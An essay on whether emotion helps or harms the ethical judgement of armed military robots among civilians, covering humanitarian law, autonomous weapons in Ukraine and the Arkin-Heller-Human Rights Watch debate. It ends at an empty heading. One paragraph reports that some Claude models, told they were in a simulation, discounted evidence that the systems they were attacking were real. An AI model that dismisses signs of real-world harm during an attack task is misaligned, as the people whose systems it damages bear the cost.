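# Whether emotions help or hurt ethical judgement in military robots operating among civilians

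## The question and the background it needs

The debate over emotion in military robots is about who, or what, makes better decisions on the use of force where most people are civilians. Suppose a soldier is guarding a checkpoint on a road into a town at dusk. A car comes round the bend a hundred metres away at 50 kilometres an hour and does not slow down. The driver may be a bomber, a father taking a sick child to hospital, or somebody who did not see the sign. The soldier has about seven seconds before the car reaches the barrier to judge who is in it, what they intend, and what a stray bullet might do to the people walking behind. In that time the soldier must also decide whether to signal, fire a warning shot, shoot at the engine or shoot at the driver.

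An armed robot could stand at the same barrier with nobody to consult. It would not panic or grieve for a friend killed in a car bombing the week before. Some roboticists and lawyers think it could therefore judge better. Others think that a machine that has never been afraid will not recognise a frightened driver, and will kill people a soldier would have spared.

### The legal terms

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, sets the standard for soldiers and for anyone who uses a robot in their place. Its central rule for this subject is *distinction*, which requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and military objects. If riflemen are on a roof and a family is in the flat below, a soldier may fire at the riflemen but may not aim at the family.

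*Combatants* are, roughly, members of a warring side's armed forces, apart from medics and chaplains. People outside the armed forces are *civilians*. An infantryman asleep in barracks is a combatant and a lawful target, while a clerk who hates the occupying army and shouts at its patrols is a civilian. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. *Noncombatant* is a wider term for anyone the law protects from attack, including captured soldiers and civilians taking no direct part in the fighting.

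Civilians lose their protection only during *direct participation in hostilities*, meaning while they carry out specific hostile acts. A shopkeeper is a lawful target while burying a bomb under the road, but not while selling bread to fighters. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets this body of law, holds that someone who fights continuously for an organised armed group remains a lawful target between attacks as well. From a distance, a man in ordinary clothes burying a bomb looks much like a man mending a water pipe.

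A fighter who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", has surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become too badly hurt to defend himself, and attackers must leave him alone. In a recent example from Ukraine, the deputy commander of NC13, a unit that fights with ground robots, told Reuters journalists that at least two enemy soldiers had surrendered to the machines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. People steer those robots from a command centre, so someone at a screen had to recognise the surrender and hold fire.

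*Proportionality* limits the harm an attack may do to civilians who are not its target. Attackers must call off an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander may destroy a mortar that is shelling a village even if a farmhand nearby will probably die, but may not flatten a block of flats full of families to kill one sentry. Nobody has a formula for the cases in between. In Asia Times in 2026, the political theorist Elke Schwarz and the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey argue that militaries may put numbers on both civilian harm and military advantage, but that the legal judgement stays qualitative.

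*Rules of engagement* are a commander's orders about when troops may use force. They may be stricter than the law but may not permit what it forbids. At the checkpoint, they might require a light signal, then a warning shot, then a shot at the tyres, and allow fire at the driver only as a last resort. A robot could follow that sequence quite easily. Deciding whether the car is a threat is harder, because that depends on what the driver intends, which no sensor measures directly.

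### Autonomous weapons and their use by late 2026

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same wording. In 2026 the government experts who meet in Geneva under a UN arms convention agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, as Lundgren and Wood report in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

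The definition is broad. It covers missiles that home on radar transmitters, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, so autonomous weapons have existed for decades. A landmine in the road would "select" the car by its weight, though nobody would say it had judgement. Lundgren and Wood point out that the American wording, read strictly, would also cover human soldiers and would stop covering a weapon whenever it broke down. They therefore specify a machine-based system and define it by what it can do when it works properly. Britain's defence ministry once used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definition is more useful for the dispute about emotion, because that dispute concerns what happens when no person makes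 the final choice, however simple or clever the machine is.

By late 2026 armed robots were common in Ukraine, but people still chose most of the targets. The ground robots were mainly remote-controlled. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) puts the Ukrainian fleet at several thousand vehicles. It describes how operators killed a five-man Russian squad north of Dobropillya with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with large-calibre machine guns. Satellite links made such attacks possible by keeping operators connected for longer than ordinary radio could.

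The number of military ground robots is rising quickly. In April, President Zelenskyy ordered 50,000 for the Ukrainian military, according to *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026). Many of these vehicles carry supplies in and wounded soldiers out, and *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.News, 2026) reports 31,398 such missions in October alone. In early November, Russian sources described an assault near Lyman by 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others packed with explosives (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). No soldiers went in with the robots, and Russian drones stopped them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026).

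Software has begun to drive some military robots. One Ukrainian robot covered nearly 20 kilometres without an operator's intervention, according to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. The robot navigated autonomously but did not choose targets. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's centre for artificial intelligence, said the aim was effectiveness on the battlefield, not complete autonomy.

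Humans already play a smaller part in attacks by aerial drones. A pilot marks an object on the video screen, and the onboard computer locks onto those pixels and steers the drone into the object even if the radio link fails. Krone's *KI am Schlachtfeld*, which describes this "pixel lock", adds that Ukraine's forces require a human order for every attack as a matter of principle, although no law obliges them to.

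A Russian drone that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 appears to have gone further. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Ukrainian experts concluded from the wreckage that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, and that as it approached, its computer picked the final target, perhaps propane tanks, from the types of object it had been trained to recognise. The experts found a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna through which a pilot could have steered. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind, according to Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*.

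The wreckage is good evidence that the drone chose its own aim point, but much weaker evidence about how a machine would judge people, because the drone was looking for an object and the people who launched it had already picked a petrol station in a city. Meduza, citing the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, reports that Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in occupied Crimea.

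Such systems remain unreliable. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) cites Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who says that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Bondar has also said autonomous drone technology falls short of its promise. A ground robot that watches a busy street and decides for itself whom to shoot is probably further away. According to Noone, drones have trouble crossing the churned-up terrain of the front even with the latest machine vision.

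### Emotion, empathy and judgement

The word "emotion" has two meanings that are easy to confuse when discussing machines. *Felt emotion* is emotion as a person experiences it, in the body and consciously. The soldier's heart races, his hands sweat and he knows that he is afraid. *Functional emotion* is an internal state that changes a machine's behaviour as an emotion changes a person's, whether or not the machine feels anything. An engineer could reproduce some of fear's effects in the checkpoint robot by giving it a number that rises as the car gets closer and faster, and programming it to scan more often and back away from the barrier as the number rises.

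Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever feel emotion. Much of the practical dispute can go on without an answer, since the driver's survival depends on what the robot does. The answer matters more to people who object to robots killing because they think whoever kills should feel the weight of it. A functional state that was not felt would not meet that objection, however well it worked.

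Empathy needs a similar division. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing what another person feels or intends, without necessarily sharing it. A guard uses it when he works out from a driver's rigid posture that she is panicking and has hit the wrong pedal. *Affective empathy* is sharing or being moved by another person's feelings, as when her terror troubles the guard and makes him want to spare her. A good swindler has plenty of cognitive empathy but may have very little affective empathy, so understanding people doesn't guarantee kindness towards them. It is less clear whether anyone can understand people well without ever having shared their feelings, and much of the argument about robots depends on the answer.

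Emotion might affect the guard's judgement in three ways. It might *distort* his judgement, as when fear makes him mistake a telephone for a gun, or anger at yesterday's bombing makes him want the driver to be guilty. It might *inform* him about other people, because he knows from his own experience how someone who is frightened but not hostile behaves. And it might *restrain* him, because pity or dread of killing could stop him from shooting even when the law would allow it. A single emotion can have more than one of these effects. The fear that makes him misread the telephone may also help him to recognise the driver's fear.

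Evidence for one effect does not settle the others. If a survey showed that angry soldiers mistreat civilians more often, that would support the claim that emotion distorts judgement, but it would not show that a machine without anger can recognise a civilian. If patients who feel no fear were bad at recognising it in faces, that would suggest that emotion informs human judgement, but a machine might still learn to recognise frightened faces in another way, such as from thousands of labelled photographs. The claim that emotion restrains soldiers needs separate evidence, because a soldier can understand that a prisoner is helpless and still shoot him.

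In legal debates, according to Greipl in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rupture of the Rationalist Assumption of IHL Decisions*, supporters of autonomous weapons point to the absence of anger, fear and rage, while critics point to the absence of empathy and compassion. The two sides often argue past each other, because both observations can be true of the same machine. A robot without emotion would lack both the harmful and the useful effects of emotion, so how it compares with a soldier depends on how large those effects are.

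### Where the dispute began

The present dispute goes back to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who in 2006 began work for the US Army on software to keep armed robots within the law of war. Arkin thought that robots without fear or anger might eventually obey that law better than soldiers do. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2014) hoped that such weapons would reduce civilian casualties. In 2012 the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the cognitive scientist Paul Bello replied, in the chapter *Robotic Warfare*, that a robot working among civilians would need something like emotion to understand them. That November, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them, partly because the weapons would lack human qualities that restrain people from killing civilians.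 An international coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013 (Human Rights Watch, *Shaking the Foundations*), and 117 states agreed that November to hold a first meeting of experts on the subject.

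## The argument that emotion impairs judgement in war

The case for robots without emotion rests on a comparison with soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin wrote that he did not expect any machine to behave perfectly in battle, but was convinced that machines could behave better than people. He listed six advantages that future robots might have. Three concern self-preservation, emotion and a habit of mind called scenario fulfilment. The other three concern sensors, speed and the monitoring of other soldiers, and would matter even if soldiers were always calm.

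### Self-preservation, anger and expectation

A robot does not need to protect itself. At the checkpoint, a soldier who is unsure about the car has to weigh the driver's life against his own, and he might die if he waits two more seconds to see whether the car brakes. A commander can accept losing a robot, so the robot can wait, roll forward for a closer look, or let the car hit it. Arkin called this a "first-do-no-harm" strategy. He thought robots could take risks to protect noncombatants, which soldiers are trained to do but sometimes find hard.

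This advantage has less to do with emotion than it seems. A perfectly calm guard would still have a reason to shoot, because the car might still kill him. The driver is safer with a robot because the guard's life is no longer at stake. A remote-controlled robot has the same benefit, since the person deciding whether to shoot is somewhere safe. The advantage also shrinks when there are people behind the barrier, such as a queue of pedestrians, because letting a car bomb through would endanger them as well as the robot.

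Arkin cited reports of abuses by drone crews and warned that technology which puts killers far from their victims enables "numbed killing", without regret. If he is right, these operators feel too little, which fits badly with the argument that emotion impairs judgement.

Arkin's most direct claim about emotion is that engineers can build robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. For support he quoted *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in which the philosopher Michael Walzer wrote that fear and hysteria are never far away in combat and "press us toward fearful measures and criminal behavior". Arkin added that autonomous machines need not suffer similarly. He also relied on a US Army survey from Iraq in which angry soldiers were more likely to report mistreating noncombatants. Walzer's remark is a reason to think that fear causes some crimes, but it is not evidence of how many.

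In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) argued that a robot's lack of emotion is no special merit. He objected that describing robots as designed "without emotions" implies that they would otherwise have some. A former Pentagon official had praised robots because they are never afraid and do not care if someone has just shot the man next to them. Sharkey answered that the same was true of a landmine and of his washing machine. A landmine at a checkpoint would feel no anger towards a driver but would still kill him. The absence of anger can therefore help only if the machine is good at telling who is a threat.

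*Scenario fulfilment* is the tendency to fit new information into the situation one already expects. A guard who has heard a warning about a white car may read a white car's speed as an attack, the driver's raised hand as a signal to an accomplice and the child seat in the back as a disguise. Arkin's example was the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He thought robots need not reason this way. He described scenario fulfilment as a failing of people under stress, which links it to fear. But calm people also look for evidence that they are right, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias.

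Software may be prone to something similar. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that some of its Claude models, told they were in a simulation, had discounted evidence that the computer systems they were attacking were real. When separate copies of one model saw each piece of evidence alone, they judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system, but during the attack the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The behaviour is comparable because an early assumption affected how later evidence was treated. Anthropic could not determine the cause, so the comparison does not extend to it, and a language model told that it is in an exercise is very different from a robot watching a road.

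### Sensors, speed and witnesses

The other advantages Arkin saw in robots do not depend on emotion. He expected them to have sensors better than human eyes and ears, such as through-wall radar and instruments that detect sound or ground vibrations, and to combine reports from many sources faster than any person could. He also thought a robot working alongside soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, which might make violations less likely.

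Any of these could save the driver. A thermal camera might show two small children on the back seat, and a fast computer might use the seven seconds to check the number plate against a list of stolen cars. But an army could also give the soldier the camera, the computer and the list. If a robot with a thermal camera made fewer mistakes at dusk than a soldier without one, that would be weak evidence about the effects of fear. A fair test of the claims about emotion would give both the same view of the car, the same time to decide and the same chance of surviving a wrong guess.

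Arkin could also be right that robots might protect civilians better because they see more, even if fear and anger have never done much harm to soldiers' judgement.

### The soldier in the comparison

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised soldier. This soldier sees the world accurately, reasons well, sets anger and fear aside and does what he has decided to do. In Heller's view, decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists.

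Heller illustrated this with a scenario that Human Rights Watch had used to argue against robots. Children are pointing realistic toy guns at a soldier while their mother looks on. To spare them, the soldier has to see that the mother is afraid rather than angry and that the children are playing, conclude that they are not directly participating in hostilities, and lower his rifle in time. Heller then changed the soldier to a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a close friend die and is terrified of being next. The fighting around him is loud and hot, and the boys are now fifteen. Heller wrote that this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake at one of these steps.

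Heller attributes soldiers' poor judgement to mental shortcuts, exhaustion, noise, heat and the pressure to agree with the group, as well as to emotion. One of his examples is a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A commander hunting three enemy officials learns that three men in tan uniforms are heading for the border in a white jeep with a black roof. He sends a drone to destroy a jeep that fits the description and kills civilians, because he never asked how many cars in the area looked like that. Nobody in the example is angry or afraid, and knowing how many local jeeps fit the description would have helped the commander more than being calmer. Even if Heller is right that soldiers judge badly, emotion may not be the main reason.

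### Better than whom?

Arkin and Heller both judge robots against the soldiers they would replace. Arkin (2015) called the human record an "unfortunate low bar". Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, described the test as "strictly relational". Under this test, a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if the weapon can follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers can, and the state must show that it can.

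Much of the dispute depends on the standard used to judge the robots, so people who agree on every fact about fear and anger can still disagree about using them. Suppose that out of every 1,000 innocent drivers who fail to stop at a barrier, soldiers kill five and robots kill three. By Arkin's and Heller's standard, the army should use the robots because they would kill two fewer of these drivers. Someone who thinks a weapon must recognise civilians almost without fail before it may choose targets will reject the robots because of the three deaths. Others think only a being who understands death may decide to kill, and they would reject even a robot that never made a mistake.

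In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) accepted that soldiers are flawed but accused Heller of idealising the machine. They wanted to compare soldiers with autonomous violence as it actually occurs. Heller had relied on a company's figure of 94.78% for the accuracy of object recognition. His figure of nearly 95% for telling real guns from fake ones came from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Newer software may well score higher, but a test in a shopping mall would still be weak evidence of how it performs on a battlefield.

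Heller agreed that nobody should take companies' claims on trust. He also conceded in 2025 that machines might need decades to match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, and might never do so, although he expected them to do well much sooner in the air and at sea. Arkin, too, was least confident about the places where soldiers and civilians are hardest to tell apart. He recommended autonomous weapons for narrow missions such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and for wars between states rather than counterinsurgencies, so that they would be less likely to meet civilians. He supported a moratorium until researchers knew whether the machines could protect noncombatants better.

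A comparison also needs figures for human mistakes, which are scarce. The legal scholar Marta Bo raised this problem in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), where AWS stands for autonomous weapon systems. Heller answered that psychologists' experiments and records of soldiers' marksmanship indicate how often soldiers are likely to err. That is a reasonable start, but marksmanship records don't show how often soldiers mistake someone like the driver for a target.

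*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) goes further, arguing that one cannot directly compare a machine's reliability at a task with a person's, because the machine's reliability depends on who is using it and where. This seems too strong if it rules out every comparison. An army could compare how many innocent people die at checkpoints with armed robots and at similar checkpoints without them. But the result would apply only to those crews on those roads, and would not justify using the same robot in a crowded market.

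### Errors that remain without fear

Arkin himself listed reasons why troops commit war crimes. Some are emotional, such as a wish for revenge after heavy losses, overpowering frustration and pleasure in the power to kill. But the list also includes unclear orders, poor training, rapid turnover of commanders, the lack of a clearly defined enemy and pressure for a high body count. A robot would not want revenge for a dead friend, but it could still receive an unclear order or a quota of kills, and it would carry out either without anger or doubt.

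Arkin took another dozen ways people come to kill civilians from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*. They include ethnic cleansing, looting and the belief that killing civilians will help to win the war. He wrote that such thinking was alien to artificial intelligence. But people who plan a massacre need only a machine that obeys them, whether or not it shares their reasons. Arkin's answer is the ethical governor, a proposed software component that would block attacks that break coded rules of war. Civilians' safety would then depend on the quality of the rules and the honesty of whoever can change them.

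In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) followed the mathematician Norbert Wiener in arguing that as machines take over human work and killing becomes more systematic, armies apply lethal force more dispassionately and violence increases. They are concerned with how much killing a military organisation does, whereas Arkin is mainly concerned with how well each decision is made. For example, robots could make better decisions than soldiers at each checkpoint, while their army, no longer worried about losing soldiers, set up ten times as many checkpoints.

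Robots can also learn people's mistakes. Suppose engineers train the checkpoint robot on video from earlier patrols, in which soldiers labelled each person as hostile or harmless. If those soldiers were frightened of young men on motorbikes, the robot will probably learn to treat young men on motorbikes as threats, even though it feels no fear itself. Schwarz and Renic add that developers tend to build and test autonomous systems on rather small samples of data, some of them artificial or unsuitable.

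Heller replied that soldiers are biased too, and that machines are easier to improve. A robot can practise in far more situations than a soldier because it does not need food, sleep or leave. Training exercises cannot give soldiers a realistic fear of death, so they first face it when civilians' lives are already at risk, but engineers do not have to reproduce that fear for a robot. Heller also pointed out that researchers have reduced bias in several non-military uses of AI. These are good reasons to expect progress, but extra practice helps only if it resembles the war, which Schwarz and Renic doubt. A software fault also has a wider effect than one soldier's prejudice at one checkpoint, because it affects every checkpoint where the army installs the software until an engineer notices the fault and corrects every copy.

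### Training soldiers instead

Sharkey argued that even though soldiers sometimes behave unethically, this does not show that robots would do better. He dismissed more ethical robots as "hopeware" and wanted the money spent on finding out where and when soldiers' ethical reasoning breaks down. He thought armies should then train soldiers better, monitor them more closely and hold them more accountable.

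Heller thought this would achieve little, because people can hardly ever "debias" their judgement in combat. He cited a review, written for the US Army, of techniques such as considering the opposite of what one is about to decide. These techniques replace intuition with analysis, and a guard with seven seconds has little time for it. Canadian defence researchers found that teaching people about their biases does not reliably help. Other studies suggest that soldiers who try to suppress an emotion may intensify it. According to Heller, the only promising technique for emotion is to change the setting in which people choose, as a cafeteria does when it puts healthy food before junk food. He ruled this out for war, because militaries do not choose the situations their soldiers encounter.

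An army cannot decide who drives up to a checkpoint, but it controls some of the conditions in which guards make decisions, including where the checkpoint is and what drivers see as they approach. Concrete blocks that force cars down to 15 kilometres an hour over the last hundred metres would give the guard about 24 seconds instead of seven. Bigger signs would alert more innocent drivers to the barrier, and shorter shifts would leave fewer guards exhausted. None of these measures requires a frightened soldier to think more clearly. Heller's evidence is also consistent with part of Sharkey's proposal, since the Canadian researchers found that people who expect to answer for their decisions do somewhat better, though they remain biased.

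Some evidence suggests that training improves conduct. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues assessed a programme for a US infantry brigade in Iraq in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*. The training took place in the winter of 2007–08, about halfway through a violent 15-month deployment. The soldiers watched film clips and discussed them with their own leaders. Afterwards they reported less unethical behaviour towards noncombatants, although some may only have become more careful about what they admitted. Few researchers have measured whether training in the law of war changes what troops do in battle, according to *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war*, a 2024 post by an individual researcher on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog.

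Training is likely to work better against cruelty than against mistakes. An angry soldier who kicks a prisoner generally knows the man is a prisoner, so a clear rule and the prospect of punishment may stop him. But a frightened soldier who mistakes a phone for a gun believes he is obeying the rules, so Heller's pessimism is much more convincing in his case.

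## The argument that reading civilians requires emotion

A robot's calm helps the driver at the checkpoint only if the robot can tell that the driver is harmless. In 2012, Guarini and Bello doubted that a robot without anything like emotion could make that judgement among civilians. Human Rights Watch drew on their chapter later that year but reached a stronger conclusion.

### What Guarini and Bello argued

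The chapter is about wars against insurgents. According to the review *Robot Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, armies once faced each other in clearly marked uniforms, but insurgents blend in with everyone else, so soldiers have to judge quickly from people's behaviour what they are thinking.

Guarini and Bello argued, roughly, that a robot working among civilians needs some way of representing or recognising emotions. Where fighters dress like civilians, a soldier or robot has to judge each person's status mostly from behaviour, and the same behaviour may be innocent or hostile. A man walking quickly towards a patrol may want help, or he may be getting close enough to throw a grenade. To decide, an observer has to attribute an intention to him. The observer cannot see that intention, but faces, voices and postures often show fear or anger, and a man who fears the patrol will probably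 do something different next from a man who hates it. In words that Heller quotes, a robot that cannot represent or recognise emotions "would be at a crippling disadvantage in the battlefield".

The step from emotion to intention is the weakest. Bombers may be terrified of dying, and a man whose brother died at this barrier may be furious with the guards without meaning to hurt them. If one in every 100 drivers who fail to stop is a bomber, and 80% of the innocent drivers and 60% of the bombers look frightened, then seeing a frightened face should lower a guard's estimate of the danger only from 1% to about 0.75%. If just 10% of bombers looked frightened, the estimate would fall to about 0.13%. A frightened face is strong evidence of innocence only if bombers rarely look frightened, and finding out whether they do requires empirical evidence.

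The step from judging people's status to judging their intentions is better supported. A robot cannot follow a rule against shooting harmless people if it cannot tell who is harmless. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* supports this step from an engineering perspective, arguing that even in a deliberately simple scenario, a robot with ethical rules must also correctly infer what the people it works with believe and intend.

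### Recognising emotion and having it

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet legal standards, partly because they could not assess people's intentions. It said that one way to assess intentions is to understand a person's emotional state, "something that can only be done if the soldier has emotions". Guarini and Bello had asked only that a robot be able to recognise emotions. A robot that had learned to tell frightened faces from angry ones could do this without having emotions itself.

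Human Rights Watch supported its claim with a sentence from Guarini and Bello's chapter, in which they wrote that a system without emotion could not predict other people's emotions or actions from its own states, because it has no such states. But it left out a parenthesis. In the full sentence, which Heller reproduces, Guarini and Bello ruled out only a system that lacks both emotion and "some sort of proto-emotional functional counterpart" of it. So they allowed that functional emotion might be enough, perhaps something like the number that rises in the checkpoint robot as a car approaches.

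The sentence also covers only one method of prediction, consulting one's own states. A ship's steward who has never been seasick cannot predict what a seasick passenger will do by remembering how it felt, but he may predict it very well if he has looked after hundreds of them.

Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which produced *Losing Humanity* with Human Rights Watch, has also made the point less strongly. The clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* objects that these weapons would be unable "to accurately approximate human judgment and emotion". Guarini and Bello allowed for something close to an approximation of emotion in their parenthesis. On this wording, a machine would not have to feel anything, and the dispute is about whether engineers can build a good enough approximation.

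### Simulation theory

Whether a robot would need emotions of its own depends partly on how people understand each other. Wikipedia's *Theory of mind* describes two contrasting philosophical accounts. According to *theory-theory*, people reason about others using folk psychology, an informal theory of how minds work. The guard at the checkpoint might know that frightened drivers tend to make clumsy mistakes. He sees that a driver is frightened and concludes from this generalisation that the car's speed may be a mistake.

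According to *simulation theory*, the guard uses his own mind as a model of the driver's. He imagines sitting at the wheel at dusk, with a light flashing in his eyes and armed strangers shouting. He lets his reactions run without acting on them, notices that he would panic and might hit the wrong pedal, and attributes the same panic to the driver. This simulation depends on his own capacity for panic, rather than on a generalisation about frightened drivers.

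If people read emotions by simulating them, a being that could not feel fear could not recognise it in others this way, so simulation theory would support Human Rights Watch. But other methods might also work. Human Rights Watch would also need to show that the alternatives, such as generalisations or patterns learned from data, are too inaccurate to use around civilians. Tests of people who feel no fear, and of machines that feel nothing, provide direct evidence on that question. A robot might also simulate emotions using functional states instead of felt ones.

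Simulation theory may not be the right account of how people attribute mental states. Cappuccio and colleagues, who study how soldiers interpret robots, describe numerous competing models. People may well use more than one method, depending on whom they are looking at.

Some evidence suggests that soldiers may not use their emotions to understand foreign civilians. Heller quotes the psychologist Daniel Ames, who found in 2004 that people project their own attitudes and qualities onto those they consider similar to themselves, but rely more on stereotypes with those they consider different. A foreign soldier guarding a road into an occupied town will probably see a driver as different. He may then rely on a stereotype and never imagine himself in the driver's place, even though his emotions would help him understand the driver. This is a problem for the argument that soldiers understand civilians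 through shared feeling, because many of the civilians at risk are foreigners to the soldiers who meet them.

### The mother and the toy guns

The best-known example of this argument comes from Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. Human Rights Watch wrote that a soldier could identify with the mother's fear and the children's game, whereas an autonomous weapon "might see only a person running toward it and two armed individuals".

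| What the soldier can see or hear | What he has to work out |
|---|---|
| Two small figures with gun-shaped objects and an adult running in his direction | The small figures are children, and the adult is running after them, not at him |
| The guns' colour, size and material | Whether they can fire |
| Shouted words, perhaps in a language he does not speak | She is telling the children to stop |
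| Wide eyes, a strained voice | She is afraid, not angry |
| Where she looks and what she does with her hands | She is afraid that he will shoot the children by mistake |
| The children laughing, taking turns and watching each other | They are playing |
| All of the above | Nobody is taking a direct part in hostilities, so he must hold his fire |

Most of what it takes to read this scene has little to do with emotion. A soldier needs object recognition to tell whether the guns are plastic and knowledge of the language to understand what the mother is shouting. Recognising a game takes some experience of children, which a soldier has because he was once a child, but it doesn't obviously depend on feeling any particular emotion at the time.

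Emotion matters most when the soldier interprets the mother's face. Correctly labelling her expression as fear is not enough, because the mother of two young fighters about to open fire would also be afraid for them, and her eyes might be just as wide. The soldier has to understand what she is afraid of. Fussi, in *Affective Responses to Embodied Intelligence*, notes that philosophers and psychologists have long made a similar point about expressions in general. A woman may look angry because somebody insulted her or because she missed her train, and nobody can tell which without knowing her situation.

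Simulation, or imagining oneself in another person's position, would help most in understanding why a civilian is afraid. A soldier who imagines being a frightened parent grasps both the fear and the reason for it. A robot that had learned only to label facial expressions could identify the fear but would still have to find out its cause.

### The legal reply

Heller and Marco Sassóli, a professor of international law, both answer that applying the law of war depends mostly on what people wear and do, so soldiers rarely need to know what anyone is thinking. Sassóli argued in 2014 that even a human soldier never knows another person's intent and has no duty to inquire into it. In his view, the soldier responds to objective signs of danger, and a machine could do the same.

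The reply is most convincing when fighters wear uniforms. An attacker can recognise a soldier, or a militia member who wears a fixed sign, by clothing or a badge, whatever the wearer feels about the war. Critics of autonomous weapons mostly accept this. The point limits the scope of Guarini and Bello's argument but doesn't answer it, because they were writing about places where the fighters wear no uniform.

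Surrender is more contested. The First Additional Protocol protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2015 that the actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and types of unit, and that opposing sides may follow different conventions. He concluded that recognising surrender is "fundamentally a question of recognizing an intention". Heller replied that the expression is what matters, and that the accepted expressions are few. According to a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, soldiers surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, or by ceasing fire and coming out of shelter with a white flag. An aircrew waggles the wings while opening the cockpit, if possible, and a ship's crew ceases fire and lowers the flag. A soldier who wants to surrender but keeps shooting remains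 a lawful target. A robot would need to recognise the signal, and Heller cites Nathan Gabriel Wood, who wrote in a 2023 article that existing autonomous weapons can recognise raised hands.

Heller is right about the ordinary cases, but the commentary introduces its examples with the words "in general". The Protocol also protects anyone an attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A man with a shattered arm cannot raise both hands, and a crew escaping a burning vehicle may have no white flag. Sparrow's point holds in such cases, because an observer has to interpret what these people are trying to convey.

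Sparrow also raised the problem of *perfidy*, which is the crime of inviting an enemy to trust in one's legal protection in order to betray that trust. A fighter might put his hands up, wait for soldiers to approach and then shoot them. Sparrow thought that a robot would have to tell real intentions from feigned ones, which is much harder than recognising the signal. Heller agreed, but pointed out that the law requires attackers to respect a surrender, whatever they suspect, until the person does something hostile. A robot could watch for a hand moving towards a rifle, and it could risk waiting longer than a soldier before firing.

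Heller added that soldiers are evidently bad at detecting perfidy, because fighters have been feigning protected status for decades, if not centuries. The trick usually exposes whoever tries it to enemy fire, so it would have died out if soldiers could generally see through it. But its survival shows only that soldiers are sometimes fooled, since desperate fighters might keep using a trick that worked one time in five. Heller also admitted that there is no obvious way to compare soldiers with machines.

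Direct participation in hostilities is the hardest case for the legal reply, because it concerns civilians. The Red Cross committee's examples include firing at the enemy, marking targets and delivering ammunition to the front line. The act must be designed to support one side in the conflict, which the committee judges by the act's objective purpose and generally not by the person's state of mind. A man who carries shells to the front only because he needs the money still counts as participating.

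This answers the question of which facts make a civilian a lawful target, but someone still has to establish those facts. Suppose a man on a balcony is watching a patrol and talking on his phone. He may be marking a target by giving the patrol's position to a mortar crew, or he may be telling his wife to stay indoors. The two acts look identical from the street, so an observer who cannot hear the call has to guess his intention from his behaviour. That intention may be legally irrelevant and still be the best available evidence of what he is doing. Guarini and Bello's argument is about evidence, so it still stands, though it applies to fewer situations than they suggested.

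Rules of engagement also make intention relevant, because they often let troops fire at somebody who shows "hostile intent" before he has attacked anyone. Thomas Gregory, in a 2019 article on checkpoints that Heller cites, complained that debates about hostile intent tend to assume that soldiers apply the rules rationally, and to leave out feelings and intuitions. The guard watching the car likewise has to decide whether someone is about to attack him.

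### Heller's concession and the exhausted soldier

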